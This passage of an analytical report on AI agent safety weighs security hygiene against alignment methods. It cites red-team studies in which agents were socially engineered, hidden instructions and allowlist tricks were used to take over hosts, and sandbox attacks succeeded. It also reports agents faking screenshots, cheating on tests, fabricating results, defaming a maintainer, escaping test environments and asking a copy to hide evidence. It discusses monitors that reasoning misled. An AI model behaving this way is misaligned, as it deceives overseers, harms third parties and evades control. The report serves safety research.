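Simulated approval stopped all the harm, but with GPT-5.6-luna it appeared to stop much of the work as well.

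| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with approval than without it. Approval is unlikely to make an agent more capable, so the approval runs probably contained easier tasks, which would make the fall in GPT-5.6-luna's completion rate more striking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model waited at the approval prompt or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed.

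The simulated user was also a better approver than most people, because it approved only actions the task had asked for and never got tired. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code and found that they became more lenient with practice. Between their least and most experienced periods, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same time, so a general loosening of standards doesn't explain the change, though better code from the agents might explain part of it.

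Approval prompts often leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For instance, a prompt to run a set-up script doesn't show what the script will delete. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes the same limit in its analysis of the OpenClaw inbox. If the assistant had deleted the emails through a general command line, a rule requiring approval could have flagged the command but not the individual emails.

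Harm in the reruns most often occurred because the task itself asked for the harmful step. Even a tireless approver would allow that step if they approved whatever the task required. The harmful actions in the approval runs were therefore probably mostly outside the task.

Requiring approval does seem to make coding agents less likely to do more than a harmless request calls for, such as deleting unrelated files. Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured rates of 5.4% to 27.7% for such behaviour in three products that let the agent act freely, and 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The products also differ in other ways, so approval may not explain the whole gap. *SNARE* (2026), which tested five models in each of four products, attributes 56% of the variation in such behaviour to the agent's scaffolding. Wang and colleagues could not have detected this effect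 in their main runs, which used a single scaffolding.

### Agents without restrictions

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server, unrestricted command-line access and the ability to rewrite their own instructions. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

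Many of the attacks needed no technical skill. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the email that contained it. A researcher changed her chat name to match an agent's owner, and the agent detected that the account was different. When a researcher using the owner's name opened a new private conversation, the agent had no record of the earlier attempt and deleted its own memory and instruction files on request.

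The agents also resisted some attacks, including disguised instructions, fake system messages and a request to forge an email's sender. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that particular failures are possible and didn't estimate how often those failures occur. The study also can't show whether restrictions work, because the agents had hardly any.

Kodathala classifies seven of the study's eleven cases as failures of identity or authorisation, in which an agent took an action that no authorised person had requested. Two more involved exhausted resources, and the last two were outside the scope of access control. Kodathala argues from this that software outside the agent should check every request, and built the software that the paper tests.

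The total is plausible, but two classifications don't fit the original study well. Kodathala counts a case of agents spreading unsafe behaviour to each other, but the corresponding case in *Agents of Chaos* is mainly about two agents working out how to download research papers. Kodathala excludes the case of an agent that wiped its own email set-up, treating this as a destructive action its owner was entitled to take, but in the original a stranger had asked for it. Correcting both would leave the total at seven.

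Least privilege would have helped with some of the seven. An agent that answers mail doesn't need unrestricted command-line access, and making the instruction file read-only would have protected it from the impostor. Least privilege would not have protected the 124 emails, since the agent had to read its owner's mail. Protecting them would have required checking who was asking. Websites do this with every login, but it is difficult for an agent that takes requests from several people by chat and email. Kodathala's software has each user's device sign every message. Without that identity check, it would have blocked only four of the nine cases within its scope instead of all nine.

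### Penetration tests of two company systems

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that the authors' team at IBM Research carried out, with permission, on two commercial agent systems in 2025. They were able to run their own commands on the host machines in both systems.

The first system was an assistant that fixes reported software problems. It had three protections, and all of them failed:

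- **Approval.** A project owner had to tag a problem report before the assistant would act on it. Attackers could hide instructions in formatting that the owner's screen didn't show.
- **A list of approved commands.** Some commands on the list had little-known features that could run other commands.
- **Monitoring.** The company's existing system did not flag the attack, because the activity came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

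The second system let customers build their own agents and run code on the company's machines. The model identified the testers' code as possibly unsafe but ran it anyway. The machine had no limits on outbound traffic, and it held security certificates and files left over from earlier sessions.

In both tests, the attackers took control by making the machine connect to their own server. An ordinary egress filter would have blocked that connection, and narrower access would have kept the first assistant away from copies of other customers' code. These serious lapses in basic hygiene support the access view. The monitoring failure is harder to classify. The company had logging, but its alerts were designed for internal programs that behave predictably, and an agent that runs code it has just written does not. Eykholt and colleagues recommend least privilege, egress filtering and better logs.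 They also recommend permissions that depend on the user, the data and the task, which is agent-specific engineering.

### Tests against operating-system protections

For decades, operating systems have dealt with untrusted programs by isolating them from each other, limiting their access and protecting the logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four personal agents use the same protections. OpenClaw is the original, IronClaw is a version designed for security, Nanobot is a deliberately small version, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a protective container. The researchers used the recommended settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

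| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and add-ons | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
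| All successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The sandbox results are the most encouraging for ordinary hygiene. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and every attack in these tests succeeded against it. The three agents with sandboxes stopped 13 of 15 attacks, including all attempts to steal stored credentials. The other two attacks got through small gaps in the sandboxes' coverage.

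Network filtering was much weaker. NemoClaw was the only agent that refused to fetch an arbitrary web page, and all four would send messages to people they had no reason to contact. A personal agent can't work without its messaging service, so a filter has to allow that service. Blocking the unwanted messages would therefore require a list of approved recipients as well as approved network addresses.

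All four agents also gave one user's private information to another. The same model could read several people's conversations, and nothing outside the model kept those conversations separate. Giving each user a separate agent account would be an ordinary fix, though it would make a shared assistant less useful.

The attackers could alter the activity logs of every agent except Nanobot. Operating systems have long offered log files that programs can add to but not change, and an operator can send each entry to another machine as it is written.

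Most of the tests used one open model, Qwen3.5. When the researchers repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, some after rewording. Stricter settings might have stopped more attacks, but Pirch and colleagues argue that the average user can't be expected to know which settings to change.

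## What is left for alignment methods

None of the four safeguards would have stopped postmark-mcp from copying its users' email. Better behavior by the agent wouldn't have stopped it either, because the agent never saw the hidden recipient. Tying approval to the tool's exact content could have prevented the copying. Alignment methods therefore won't necessarily prevent the failures that ordinary security hygiene misses.

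### The elimination test

Three steps narrow the incidents down to the harm that depends on the model's conduct:

1. Set aside the harm that the four safeguards would have prevented. Where a verdict is "reduced", carry forward only the harm that would still have occurred.
2. Set aside what agent-specific engineering would have stopped, along with other measures outside the model, such as spending caps, pinned versions and test tasks that have a solution.
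3. Keep the rest only if the model could have avoided the harm by choosing differently with the information it had.

The Lobstar Wilde transfer remains after the first step, because the agent needed permission to send tokens, but a spending cap removes it at the second. The second step also removes EchoLeak, provided the data-flow tracking covers images in the assistant's answers. It probably removes much of what hygiene misses, since approval and data-flow tracking stopped nearly all the harm in the reruns by Wang and colleagues. The false statement about rollback at Replit remains after all three steps, because no permission setting can let an agent write reports but block false ones.

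Because the test considers security first, it understates how much harm alignment methods could prevent. It excludes the Replit deletion at the first step, although the agent could also have prevented it by respecting the code freeze. The harm left at the end is what only better conduct would avoid if every other measure were in place and working. At many companies, some of those measures are missing or don't work, so good conduct prevents more harm in practice than that remaining amount.

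### What gets through

#### Harm within the access a task needs

Most of these cases are not mainly problems for alignment methods. The Cowork agent that copied empty placeholders needed a better file tool more than training in caution. An agent that confuses two units needs a cap or better arithmetic. Alignment methods matter when a model has the relevant facts and goes ahead anyway, as some models did in the reruns even after a warning.

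#### False reports and faked results

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, describes examples from METR's Frontier Risk Report. One agent faked a screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was done. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to an estimation task and widened its margin of error so that its estimate would not look suspiciously precise. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of GPT-5.6 "fabricating research results" in the model's documentation.

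Outside checks can catch some of an agent's false reports about its work. A program can count the rows in a database, and a person can open the web application. But checking a research result may mean repeating the research, which takes about as much work as doing it without the agent. That leaves alignment methods to deal with the reports that nobody can check with reasonable effort.

#### Conduct towards third parties

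In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a person behind each contribution and that he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was 1,100 words long, and about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

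According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's anonymous operator ran it on an isolated virtual machine and gave it its own accounts. That protected the operator's files but not Shambaugh. Writing a blog was part of the agent's job, so a permission check would have allowed the post, as would any network filter that let the agent do that job. A log would have added little, because the post was public and the operator left the agent running for six more days.

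Requiring a person to read each post before publication could have stopped the incident. But the operator had chosen to give the agent very little guidance, and a third party like Shambaugh can't impose such a requirement on someone else's agent.

It is uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. The operator denies having ordered the post or read it beforehand, and Shambaugh believes him. Shambaugh also found that the agent published it 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night. That pattern is good evidence that the agent ran unattended, but it doesn't show what its instructions were. If the operator did order the attack, the case is deliberate misuse and falls outside the definition of an agent incident.

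The published instructions told the agent that it was a programming god, should have strong opinions and should not back down, but they did not order it to attack anyone. Milder instructions might have prevented the post, so the operator's choices and the model's conduct both contributed. Shambaugh writes that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. A model that also refused inside OpenClaw would have protected him whatever its instructions.

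#### Agents that look for unknown flaws

Developers can't fix a flaw until someone finds it. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Cutting an agent's outside connections still helps, but most useful agents need some, and each connection passes through software that may contain a flaw. For those agents, part of the protection has to come from a model that doesn't look for flaws to exploit.

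#### Work that needs looser safeguards

Some legitimate work resembles the harm a safeguard is meant to block. Anthropic ran its anti-hacking filters on the records of its three best-studied incidents. Each filter flagged more than 40% of the agent's turns, including many from before the agent reached the internet, when it was still attacking the intended target. The task description alone was enough to trigger them, so a tester who wants to measure hacking skill has to switch them off.

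A network block can still protect outsiders in most such tests, so the first step removes most of these incidents. The exceptions are tests that need a live connection, like those at AISI.

### How often models overstep without an attacker

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Secure AI Now reports that 16% of apparently successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating, a figure METR describes as a minimum. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

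Cheating can be common enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffolding. In one case the model put code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that it completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

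| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

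Everyday requests produce a different kind of overreach. Qu's benchmark contains 500 harmless tasks, which six models in four products attempted in about 7,500 runs. In one task, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some live credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials. The researchers tested each candidate task with scripted cautious, moderate and reckless agents, and kept it only if the more reckless agents set off more of its traps.

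The study also compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code never overstepped when the paragraph was included, but did in 17.1% of runs when it was removed. Removing it caused a similar rise, of 12 to 17 percentage points, in every model tested in more than one product. Owners could write such a paragraph, but they rarely list everything that is off limits. A written rule can also fail, as it did at PocketOS.

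Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. A large part of this overreach is therefore excluded at the second step, because the product around the model can prevent it. Changing the model within a single product still altered the rate by up to 15.9 points, and that part is left for alignment methods. These rates don't apply to normal use, because every task contains a trap.

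Anthropic tested newer models by replaying its incidents from just before a harmful step and letting each model choose the next turn. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But at the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75% of replays. One turn is weak evidence of how a model would behave over a run of 2,000 actions, and the newer models were continuing another model's history. Still, the results show that a newer model can be much safer in one situation without being any safer in another.

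### What training has changed

OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from changing the scaffolding and instructions. Anthropic has published better evidence on training itself. Its method adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary training task impossible, then rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without. It released the version without them, which staff found much more usable. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct.

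In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of such tasks. A grading model scored each version for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy trained on the extra tasks about 2.8. The released version's training had also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which may explain part of the gap. The scores measure how a model argues, and Anthropic has not shown how much harm the extra tasks would have prevented.

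In a second experiment, which took the opposite approach, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. It then put the model into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with flaws that were easy to exploit so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's released models never did. The model had not behaved as badly before the extra training, so the cheating tasks very likely caused the change. This result supports OpenAI's explanation of its own agents' behaviour but does not prove it, because the two companies train different models on different tasks.

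Removing such tasks is slow. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed flags on flawed environments as false alarms.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. OpenAI paused certain frontier training, including some for Astra.

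### What tests before release have missed

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. But in the hacking simulation Anthropic built after the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The earlier tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since made such exercises a standard part of its testing but expects other gaps to remain.

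A developer can at least test for every failure that has already happened. Wang and colleagues offer their reruns for this purpose and say checking a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. At that price, a developer has little reason to skip the reruns, although they mostly test for ordinary mistakes.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol about being evaluated, and that Apollo Research considered its own tests less useful as a result.

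METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because a company that notices and reports cheating would probably notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol once tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

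### What monitors caught

Anthropic ran several monitors over the records of its incidents. One, which comes with Claude Code, checks each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones, so it is closer to agent-specific engineering. Another analyzes the transcript afterwards, including the model's reasoning, and is an alignment method.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 package | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
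| Action monitor: actions it would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Transcript monitor, with reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged | Incident flagged |
| Transcript monitor, without reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | Not reported | Nothing flagged |

Seeing the models' reasoning helped the monitor in one case and misled it in another. Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. The research model's actions looked like a normal exercise, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have flagged all three incidents, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

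The research model's case also shows the limits of engineering. If the action monitor had been on, it would have let through 93% of that agent's actions, partly because it had been instructed not to block the intended hacking.

Since the summer, Anthropic has used a new monitor to flag attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. Software blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents. Its engineers built the monitor with that behaviour in mind, so new kinds of misconduct will be a harder test. Anthropic also adapted a similar monitor for training, where the company had to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection.

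Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while the model writes down its plans. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models on how their reasoning looks. Anthropic has the same policy but discovered in spring 2026 that it had accidentally trained on reasoning in a fraction of runs. Astra relies less on written reasoning than earlier models did. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by this trend and that such monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to Transformer. OpenAI still relies on this monitoring but now also requires each model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use the model.

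### Two arguments about the future

The first argument is that the residual will shrink because better models make fewer mistakes. Ordinary mistakes do seem to be declining, judging by Claude Sonnet 5.5's low rate of harm in the reruns. Cheating on impossible tasks also fell between two of Anthropic's models from early 2026. The figures come from hugobowne's *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's own tests:

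| Impossible task | Told not to cheat? | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a graphical interface | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a graphical interface | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model improved most at following an instruction. But progress has not been steady. Mythos 5 behaved worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for detected cheating. Better behavior seems to depend on what a developer trains for and doesn't come automatically with greater ability.

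The second argument is that more capable models will find more gaps. According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far and also as the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* says the risk is greater because a more capable model can do more damage when it oversteps, its methods are harder for people to follow, and its owners are tempted to supervise it less.

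Both arguments can be right, because they concern different factors in the expected harm. If an agent attempts N tasks, oversteps in a share p of them and does average damage D each time, the expected harm is N × p × D. Better conduct lowers p, while greater ability and trust raise D and N. On graphical tasks without an instruction, p was 13.3% for Mythos Preview and 24.0% for the older model. Owners would cancel that gain by giving the newer model 1.8 times as many such tasks.

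The evidence on ability favours the second argument, since OpenAI's agents found a way out through a previously unknown flaw and Astra is even better at finding such flaws. But the evidence on willingness doesn't favour it, because Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight models in Anthropic's sandbox simulation, was the only one that never tried to get out. This suggests that a skilled model can stay within its limits, at least when it may suspect a test.

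A developer could check whether that restraint is real by comparing test results with what its monitors find in the model's daily work inside the company. If overreach fell in both, the improvement would probably be real, but if it fell only in tests, the model would more likely have learned to recognise when it is being tested. METR points out that an outside evaluator can't do this before a release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.
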